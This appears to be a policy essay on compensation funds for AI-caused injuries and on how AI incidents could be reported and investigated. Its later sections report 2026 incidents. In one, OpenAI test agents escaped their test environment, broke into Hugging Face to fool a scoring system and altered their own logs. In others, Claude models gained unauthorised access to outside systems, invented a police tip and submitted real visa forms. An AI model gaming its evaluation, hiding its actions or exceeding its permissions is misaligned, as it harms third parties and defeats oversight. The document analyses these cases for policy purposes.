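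Causation would still be hard to establish under a fund written specifically for chatbots. If 50 million adults use a chatbot, and 10 in every 100,000 adults die by suicide each year, about 5,000 users would die by suicide that year even if the chatbot had no effect. A claim would therefore have to show more than that the person had used the chatbot. Officials would have to read the conversations and decide whether the chatbot had encouraged the person or steered them away from help. That is close to deciding whether the company had designed the chatbot badly, so a no-fault fund would remove little of the difficulty a family faces in a lawsuit. Lawsuits and public enforcement seem better suited to these deaths, at least until researchers know how often chatbots contribute to them.

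**False accusations.** *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, but did not go through with it, after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a foreign bribery scandal he had helped to expose. A screenshot can prove what a chatbot wrote, but the mayor would still have had to show who had read it and how it had harmed him. He also needed a correction, and perhaps a public finding that the accusation was false, more than he needed money. A fund that pays without judging anyone cannot provide these, so such cases should stay with defamation law. A false accusation could still lead to an injury that a fund would cover, for example if police hurt someone while arresting him on a mistaken face match.

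In February 2025 OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his permission, according to Haykel. A similar failure could empty a bank account. Bank records would show that the agent made the payment, so the dispute would be about permission. The reporter had logged the agent into his grocery account himself, which could count against him in an American court. By Haykel's count, a victim who bears more than half the blame recovers nothing in 33 states, and in ten of those a victim who bears exactly half also recovers nothing. In four other states and the District of Columbia, a victim with any fault at all recovers nothing.

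A fund would remove that risk, but it would attract false claims, because a customer who regrets a purchase could blame the agent. Haykel's suggested pilot would cover only unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount. The fund should also require a record of what the customer told the agent to do. For small sums, requiring the agent's provider to refund unauthorised purchases would probably be simpler than a fund.

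### Setting the levy

Under experience rating, the fund would charge each company a levy in two parts:

levy = (1 − z) × average cost per company + z × the company's own cost

Each company's levy is a weighted average of two amounts: what the fund pays for injuries that company causes, and the fund's average cost per company. The weight on the company's own record is z, a number between 0 and 1. Insurers use formulas of this kind. If z is 0, every company pays the same, and if z is 1, each pays for exactly the injuries it causes. The levies add up to the fund's total cost whatever z is, so the fund breaks even.

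Suppose ten equal companies belong to the fund, and one of them could spend $4 million on a precaution that prevents $10 million of injuries. The precaution would reduce that company's own cost by $10 million and the average cost per company by $1 million. With z at 0, the company would save only $1 million and the other nine would share the remaining $9 million in savings, so it would not buy the precaution. With z at 0.5, it would save half of $1 million plus half of $10 million, or $5.5 million, so it would buy the precaution. In general, the company saves $1 million plus z × $9 million, which reaches $4 million when z is one third.

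The required z depends mostly on the precaution's cost relative to the harm it prevents. In a very large fund, one company barely affects the average, so z would have to be at least 0.4 in this example. If the precaution cost $8 million instead of $4 million, z would have to be almost 0.8 even with ten companies. Any z below 1 therefore leaves companies without a reason to take some worthwhile precautions.

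The example also assumes that every victim claims and that the fund pays the full cost of each injury. If only half of victims claim, the precaution saves the company half as much, and z has to be almost 0.8. If fewer than four in ten claim, no value of z is high enough. In Auckland's public hospitals in 1995, there was about one claim for every twenty compensable injuries. At that rate, the precaution would save the company only $500,000 even if z were 1.

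Finding victims could therefore improve safety more than refining the formula. Victims are easier to find with AI than in ordinary medicine, because a hospital's software can keep a record of every patient it ranked. Once investigators found a fault in an update, the fund could search those records for people who never realised the tool had failed them.

A high z can also penalize a company for bad luck. With z at 0.5, a start-up that caused one $5 million injury would owe at least $2.5 million for it. The fund should use a lower z for small companies, because their short records are weak evidence of how safe they are. The fund could also let companies challenge their levies but not the payments to injured people, so that they can't delay those payments by disputing claims.

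Levies can also depend on precautions instead of injuries. Yao suggests that insurers could charge less for AI agents with good safeguards and more for those that can drift without limits. In the example, a $3 million discount for taking the precaution would be enough even with z at 0. Companies get the discount before anyone is hurt, and they aren't penalized for bad luck. But the fund has to know which precautions work, and it often won't know this for new systems.

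The fund also has to decide which company to charge. In the teacher's case, the developer, the vendor, the contractor and the hospital all affected the ranking. Charging the vendor is simplest, since it sells the tool for this purpose and can recover the cost of a bad update through its contract with the developer. The hospital should pay something too, because it chose the threshold at which the tool raises an alarm.

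Real companies also differ in size, so the fund needs to measure how much risk each one creates for the public. The American vaccine fund can charge by the dose, but AI has no obvious equivalent. A levy on revenue would charge nothing for a free model that millions of people use, and a levy per user would charge the same for a spelling checker as for a triage tool. Better measures would be the number of patients a tool ranks or the hours a robot works. Because these measures differ by sector, there is good reason to have the separate sector funds that Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose.

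### Recourse, top-up suits and fines

Recourse can partly replace a levy based on each company's record. If the fund recovers the full cost from the responsible company one time in three, the company has the same incentive as under a levy with z at one third, leaving aside legal expenses. A fund can also combine the two methods. With z at 0.2 and a one-in-five chance of recovery, the precaution in the example saves the company about $4.2 million, which is just enough to make it worth taking.

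The fund can recover its payments only from companies that were careless or sold a defective system. Proving this is expensive, but the fund can do it more easily than a victim can. If proving that an update was faulty costs $2 million, a patient who lost $500,000 would not find it worthwhile, but a fund that had paid 40 such patients could recover $20 million. Holm and colleagues suggest transferring patients' claims to the fund for this purpose.

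The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund already combines quick payment with a way to recover the money from the company responsible. Congress created it in 1986 and gave it its main powers in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. A tax on oil has supplied much of its money. The company that owns or operates the ship is liable without proof of fault, usually up to a limit that depends on the ship's size. A fisherman who loses income first claims from that company. If it refuses, or does not settle within 90 days, he can sue or claim from the fund. If the fund pays him, it takes over his rights and pursues the company. The limit does not apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke federal safety rules, and the government can also seek penalties.

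Under a similar scheme for AI, the teacher would claim from the vendor, turn to the fund after 90 days, and leave the fund to argue with the vendor, the developer and the hospital. But oil law names the responsible company in advance, so the fisherman does not have to work out which of several companies caused the spill. An AI law would have to do the same, much as British law requires one company to answer for each self-driving car. And because the oil spill fund pays for clean-up, property damage and lost income but not personal injury, it offers no guide to medical causation.

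Victims can bring top-up suits for losses that the fund does not pay, such as pain and suffering. Haykel points to the 12 US states with no-fault car insurance, where people with severe injuries can still sue. These suits alone add little deterrence. If the fund in the example paid $6 million of the $10 million of harm, and victims recovered a quarter of the rest in court, the suits would cost the company $1 million. With equal levies, taking the precaution would save the company $1.6 million in total, still far less than the precaution costs. The better reasons for top-up suits are that they give badly injured people a hearing and can make a company's documents public.

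The fund could instead make victims choose between its payment and a lawsuit. About 97 per cent of the families of people killed on September 11 accepted payments from a special federal fund and gave up the right to sue. Those payments were generous and came from taxpayers. Fewer people would probably accept payments from a less generous AI fund.

Fines can provide the incentive that the levy doesn't. With z at 0, the expected fine for skipping the precaution has to be at least $3 million, so a regulator with a one-in-four chance of catching the company would need to fine it $12 million. With z at 0.2, the same regulator would need to fine it only $4.8 million. Either fine would lose much of its effect if the company could insure against it. An insurer that charged all ten companies the same premium would spread the fine among them, just as equal levies spread the cost of injuries. A fund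 with low z should therefore come with a ban on insuring against safety fines, like New Zealand's.

### Catastrophes

Insurance works best with many small, independent losses. A fund that expects 1,000 unrelated injuries a year will rarely have to pay for more than 1,100, so it needs only a modest reserve. But thousands of hospitals may run the same model, and one faulty update could injure patients in all of them in the same week. A fund that faces a 1 per cent chance each year of 100,000 injuries at once also averages 1,000 a year, but it needs a reserve large enough to pay for all 100,000.

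A catastrophe could also cost even a large company more than it owns, so levies and lawsuits would deter it less, for the same reason that fines deter a small start-up less. The fund could not collect from the bankrupt company, and raising levies on the surviving companies could bankrupt them too.

Erdélyi and Erdélyi thought in 2021 that a crisis was very unlikely to empty an AI fund, so they saw little need for emergency levies or public money. That assumption looks less safe now that so many businesses depend on a few general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Its stated reason is that victims and the businesses using the models could not absorb or insure such losses. But strict liability would not help victims if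 the developer ran out of money.

Even a wealthy industry's fund can be too small. At the time of BP's Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the US oil spill fund could spend at most $1 billion on a single incident. BP agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims and other costs, so victims depended on its wealth and its willingness to pay. International nuclear conventions set out in advance who pays. The plant's operator is strictly liable and must carry insurance, and the country where the plant stands must provide public money up to a set amount if the insurance is not enough.

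AI companies could also insure one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies that would enforce standards, review incidents and pool money for safety research. The levy formula works better with a small membership. With five equal members, each company bears a fifth of its own costs even when z is 0, and a fifth of everyone else's, so the members have a strong reason to inspect one another. But companies that know each other well may agree to be lenient, and any loss beyond their combined resources would still fall on victims or the government.

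Governments will come under pressure to pay for a large enough disaster whether or not they have promised to. They would do better to decide beforehand how much the fund will pay for one event, how victims will share the money if it runs short, and what developers must pay for the public guarantee, since a free guarantee would be worth most to the companies with the most dangerous systems.

### Developers abroad

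A national fund can reliably charge only the companies within its reach. Tran gives the example of a firm in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's openly available model. The local firm could pay a levy, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer would owe anything. The European design would charge the distributor of a foreign system, but there is no distributor when someone downloads a model directly.

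Companies that pay the levy would then subsidise those that do not. If a third of injuries come from systems whose makers pay nothing, the other companies have to pay 50 per cent more than the cost of the injuries they cause. Motor insurance has a similar problem. Every EU country must have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers, and in Germany insurers help to pay for it. This is affordable because most drivers have insurance. A fund for AI could not count on most makers paying, so taxpayers may have to cover injuries from models whose makers it cannot charge.

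Oil-spill law is easier to enforce against foreign companies because their ships have to dock. Operators of large foreign ships must prove that they could pay for a spill before the ships can use American ports. A regulator could demand similar proof from a foreign company that sells AI to hospitals, and could block the service if the company refused. The regulator could do little about a model that people have already copied onto their own computers.

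This problem is hardest for countries with no large AI developers, but they could borrow from the international fund for tanker spills. That fund charges companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year, rather than the companies that ship it. A country that imports most of its AI could similarly charge the banks, hospitals and retailers that use the most of it. Those businesses cannot redesign a foreign model, but they can choose a safer supplier, and a levy based partly on the injuries caused by the AI they use would give them a reason to do so.

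## Could an accident investigation board work for AI?

An investigation board could work for AI if the law let it demand logs and software from developers, which no American body can do today. In 2026 AI agents broke into other organisations' systems several times, and outsiders could investigate only as far as the developers allowed. Even so, they found things the developers had missed or the press had got wrong. AI accidents are easier to investigate than air crashes in one respect, because investigators can rerun the same software. But companies replace their models quickly, and many AI injuries look like ordinary illness or bad luck, so nobody reports them.

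### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking problems when hundreds of the agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests.

The main attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

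OpenAI had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents had been leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository, and in early July they overloaded it and caused an outage. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI investigated the outage and found that agents had compromised the repository. The attack followed a few days later. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

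Several groups investigated the incident. Hugging Face published its account on 29 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the security company CrowdStrike worked on OpenAI's investigation, and outside forensic specialists helped Hugging Face. OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks, to examine what the agents had done. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and let them talk to staff. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report.

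The independent analysis by METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scoring system worked so that they could fool it. Many press accounts said instead that the agents broke in to steal the answers. The agents could already produce answers, but the scoring system might have rejected answers obtained by cheating. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have prevented the attack. The agents also tampered with the logs of their own actions.

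Other developers could also learn from OpenAI's report that the agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a great deal of time and computing power. Nearly all the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among the hardest 22 per cent.

But OpenAI chose what the outsiders could examine. It asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, although the activity that led to the breach had begun in May. Its own report left out the instructions its researchers gave the agents, so readers cannot judge whether the wording contributed.

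When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' usage limits blocked the work, The Record reports. They turned to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the usual safety filters. An investigation board would need such access from the start.

### Anthropic's late discoveries

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own security tests. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, and it urged other developers to do similar reviews. Anthropic learned from a competitor's disclosure within days, much as airlines seem to learn from each other's accidents.

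In August, Anthropic staff were collecting material for METR, which was investigating the three incidents, when they found a batch of transcripts that Anthropic's search had missed. The transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, which had happened in January, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic might not have found it without an outside investigator's request for records.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a set of less serious incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company described their real-world impact as minimal and did not name the organisations involved, partly because those organisations asked it not to. Two cases soon became public anyway.

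In one incident, Anthropic set a small Claude model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model landed on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the police tip form. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. If it had reached them and described a real person, they might have questioned someone innocent.

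In the other case, Anthropic wanted a model to fill in a practice copy of a State Department visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted that instead. It sent one application in May and 19 in August, and the department processed none of them.

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in late September. The police heard on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Legal reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so even a very short deadline would have cut only a week or two from the 81-day delay. Better monitoring would have saved much more time, because Anthropic took about ten weeks to discover the tip. Anthropic has turned off live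 internet access in its internal tests until it is satisfied that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. But EU rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

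California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. An official from that office told a hearing in August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. That follows from the Act's wording, under which the loss of control or theft of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Lawmakers had amended the bill to limit some categories to incidents that actually cause harm and to cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

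One category, which does not require an injury, covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Someone could argue that the breach qualified because the agents tampered with their logs. That would depend on how much the breach revealed about the risk of catastrophe, which is hard to settle without the investigation that a report might have prompted.

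Even when a developer reports an incident, other companies may learn little from it. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state publishes only an annual summary without names, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The summary must also leave out anything that would reveal trade secrets or weaken a developer's security, according to the Act's text on the legal database CounselStack. NASA also removes names from pilots' reports of their mistakes, but it publishes many of the reports. Large developers must separately send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Those summaries are confidential.

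Federal policy changed quickly after Anthropic's October disclosures. A White House task force said that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, and that this was "not optional". But the task force did not explain how it would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Hoefer writes that it then put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process.

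On 16 October three federal agencies published NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. It uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for AI and defines two kinds of event:

- A control incident happens when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these actions compromise the limits its operator has set. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and it does not matter whether anyone outside the company is affected.
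- A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

If a hacker tricks an agent into misbehaving, the guidance treats the agent as having followed instructions, so the misbehavior would not be a control incident. The visa applications fit the definition well. The false tip is less clear, because Anthropic had not forbidden the model to submit forms. The tip would count only if inventing evidence broke an implicit limit, and it seems reasonable to think it did.

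These rules were written for runaway agents and catastrophes. They would mostly not apply to the case of the teacher whose sepsis the hospital's triage tool missed, because the tool was doing the task it was designed for, but doing it badly.

| Event | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Federal guidance (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI notified the authorities | No report required, according to the state | Control incident |
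| False police tip | Probably not covered | Not covered | Arguable |
| Missed sepsis | Covered once the rules for high-risk systems apply | Not covered | Not covered |

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance tells companies to coordinate with affected parties and to set up channels for outsiders to report problems, but it gives an injured person no right to an investigation.

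### What GovAI would change

GovAI's brief starts from the fact that the public learned of the 2026 incidents from independent researchers, government testers and the companies themselves, although several places already had reporting laws. It makes seven recommendations:

- Make developers report near misses. The outage at OpenAI in early July would probably have qualified.
- Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face.
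- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer. Hugging Face announced the breach five days before OpenAI publicly took responsibility.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Test safe harbours, which are promises of lighter treatment for companies that report early and honestly.
- Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

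The case for independent investigations is the strongest, since METR found out more about OpenAI's agents than the press had and indirectly exposed a gap in Anthropic's search. A rule for reporting near misses is harder to design. An agent in training may try thousands of things that its developers would not want it to do on the open internet, and if every attempt counted, officials would receive more reports than they could read. A workable rule might cover attempts that got past at least one safeguard and were stopped only by luck or the last remaining safeguard.

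### The records investigators would need

Airliners carry recorders because governments require them. AI developers decide for themselves what to record, unless a law or contract tells them otherwise. To investigate the Hugging Face breach thoroughly, a board would have needed:

- the exact version of each model, including any test version that the company never released;
- the instructions the researchers gave, and the tools and network access the agents had;
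- a complete log of the agents' actions and written reasoning;
- the alerts that monitoring systems raised, and what staff did about them.

To investigate the teacher's case, the board would need the version of the triage tool that ranked her, the data it received, the alarm setting the hospital had chosen, and the records of other patients the same version ranked.

The model version is the easiest of these to lose. A vendor that replaces its model every few weeks has no commercial reason to keep the old ones working, and without the old version nobody can rerun the case. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs for at least six months. That might not be long enough for the teacher, who could spend six months in hospital and rehabilitation before asking what happened.

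Logs also have to be protected from the agents themselves, since OpenAI's agents altered theirs. According to Hoefer, the federal guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, preserved evidence and an analysis of root causes before a system resumes work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on what more than 400 participants discussed in May, lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as future work.

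An agent's written reasoning is the closest thing to a cockpit voice recording, but it is less reliable because it may leave out what produced the agent's behaviour. Developers may also make it less informative if they train models on how their reasoning looks. METR and Redwood's account of the agents' motives relies partly on such reasoning, but it is more convincing because the agents' messages and actions are consistent with that reasoning.

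### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already had a board of this kind for computer security. President Biden ordered it in May 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its members, about 15 people from government and industry, reviewed major cyberattacks and made recommendations but could not punish anyone.

The best-known report of the US Cyber Safety Review Board, published in April 2024, was about Chinese hackers who broke into Microsoft's systems and read the email of senior American officials. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had an inadequate security culture. It also criticised the company for taking months to correct an inaccurate public explanation of the breach. Microsoft then tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. A board that cannot punish companies can therefore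 influence even a very large one, at least when its customers include the government.

The board had serious weaknesses. It could not compel anyone to give evidence. Its deputy chair worked for Google, one of Microsoft's main competitors, so another member had to take over that role for the Microsoft review. It never investigated the attack on the software company SolarWinds, although Biden had ordered it to start there.

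In January 2025, soon after President Trump took office, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, saying it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. The board was investigating how Chinese hackers had got into American telephone networks, and it never published a report on the intrusions. A president had created the board by executive order, so the next administration could dismiss its members by letter, whereas Congress would have to pass a law to abolish the NTSB.

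Congress may now create a replacement. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 18 November that the proposal came during a series of technology outages. Lawmakers also want safeguards for the government's own AI agents. A board created by statute would be harder to close, although a president could still weaken it by leaving its seats empty. Much would depend on whether the board could demand evidence from a company that refuses to cooperate and decide for itself what to investigate.

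Such ideas have some support in both parties. A day later, 26 members of the House, seven of them Republicans, launched a caucus on AI safety. It plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together to brief lawmakers after security incidents, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026).

A state could start with a smaller version. The Aspen Policy Academy, a nonpartisan training programme, has proposed one for Utah's regulatory sandbox. Officials, developers and industry experts would investigate failures together and look for root causes instead of someone to punish. Companies in the sandbox would pledge to publish the findings, according to StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?*. Utah has not adopted the plan. The state can make the pledge a condition of relaxing its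 rules, but the plan would not cover developers that never apply to the sandbox.

### How AI differs from aviation

When thousands of hospitals use the same AI model, one finding by investigators can protect all of them. The developer can often withdraw a faulty update in a day, whereas airlines may need years to fit new equipment to their aircraft.

Investigators can also rerun an AI system, which they cannot do with a crash. They could give the triage tool the teacher's data a thousand times, then change one thing, such as adding the missing blood-pressure reading, and see whether her ranking improves. Rerunning works less well for agents. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and because the agents' choices are partly random, a second run would go differently. Investigators could still test whether break-ins become rarer when agents have less time or easier tasks.

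Such tests show which conditions produce a failure, but they may not explain why the model fails. Engineers can usually trace a broken aircraft part to a crack or a design error, but nobody can yet reliably trace a model's decision to a cause among the billions of numbers that produce it. For most safety purposes this matters less than it seems, because a hospital that learns that a tool misses sepsis in confused patients can double-check those patients without knowing why. The explanation matters more when developers want to know whether a fix has removed the problem or only the cases that investigators tested.

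Speed is a bigger difficulty. The NTSB's recent major reports took 20 months on average. By then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times, and a finding about the old one might no longer apply. METR and Redwood published their analysis about six weeks after the attack ended, so an investigation can be faster, at least when its scope is narrow and the company cooperates. An AI board should probably publish early findings within weeks and revise them later.

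Few people outside the leading developers know how to investigate these systems, and the same small organisations are involved repeatedly. METR, for example, has examined incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The NTSB handles a similar shortage by borrowing engineers from manufacturers, and an AI board could borrow engineers from developers. But the engineers who best understand a developer's models usually work for that developer, and the next most knowledgeable work for its competitors, who would gain from seeing its secrets. A board would need enough permanent staff to check what the borrowed experts tell it, and would have to pay them enough to stay.

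The largest difference from aviation is that many AI injuries go unnoticed. Everyone knows when an airliner crashes, but when a triage tool misses a case of sepsis, the patient's family and doctors see only a patient who became very ill. Suppose 400 hospitals use the tool, each treats 50 patients with sepsis a month, and an update raises the share it misses from 4 to 5 per cent. A typical hospital would go from two misses a month to two or three, which nobody would notice. The total across all 400 would rise from about 800 a month to about 1,000. Chance alone would rarely move that total by more than 60, so the rise would be clear, but only to someone who could see every hospital's records.

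An AI board that waited for accidents would therefore miss much of what it was created to find. It would need regular data from hospitals and other users, much as the FAA collects data on close calls. Someone would also need to be responsible for examining the data, since the FAA had records of more than 15,000 close encounters near Washington before the collision there.

### Who should be able to use the reports?

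The dispute starts from companies' fear that others could use a candid report against them. If courts and regulators can use the reports freely, companies have a reason to write vague ones or to look less hard for incidents.

The opposite worry is that protection would let companies escape responsibility by admitting their mistakes. The White House task force expects companies to cooperate with law enforcement and to compensate any Americans they harm, which leaves little room for secrecy. Injured people also have a stronger claim to AI records than to most safety evidence, since they can rarely get the information anywhere else. The teacher could ask another doctor to read her medical notes, but she would have to rely on the vendor to show how its model ranked her.

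Logs are easier to release than interviews, for AI developers as for hospitals. Releasing logs could lead companies to keep fewer of them, so the law should require companies to keep them. An engineer who ignored an alert has the same reasons to stay quiet as the nurse who stopped checking the rankings, and deserves similar protection.

The company's own incident report falls in between. Congress wrote a compromise into a 2022 law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals. Companies will have to report major attacks to the government within 72 hours, but plaintiffs cannot use the report as evidence, and regulators cannot punish a company solely on the basis of what it reported. The law does not protect documents that the company created for any other purpose. A similar rule for AI would let the teacher obtain the vendor's logs, test results and emails,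 but not the report it sent to the board.

A safe harbour goes further by reducing penalties for those who report, and an example shows why GovAI wants to test one. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that nobody else has noticed. Reporting it would cost $5 million in claims, lawyers and lost customers. If the developer stays silent, it has a one-in-ten chance of being exposed, in which case it pays the same $5 million plus a penalty for hiding the incident. Silence is cheaper on average unless the penalty is more than $45 million, far above California's maximum of $1 million. If a safe harbour cut the cost of an early report to $1 million, a penalty of just over $5 million would be enough to make reporting cheaper.

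This calculation leaves out other reasons companies have to report. Anthropic told the police about a tip that the police had already thrown away as spam, even though the company could expect bad publicity for telling them. But a rule should not depend on every company choosing to report.

Someone has to bear the $4 million that the safe harbour saves the company. If the rule blocks claims by injured people, they pay for the improvement in reporting. If it only reduces fines, they lose nothing, but the company saves much less, because lawsuits and lost business usually cost more than fines. A no-fault fund would ease this conflict between reporting and compensation, since it could pay victims without using the report.

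Any safe harbour should have limits like those for pilots who report to NASA. It should cover unintended incidents that the company reports within days of discovery. It should not cover false statements, destroyed logs or a repeat of a failure that the company had promised to fix. It would also need an act of Congress to give companies much protection, because a federal agency's promise not to impose fines would not stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing.
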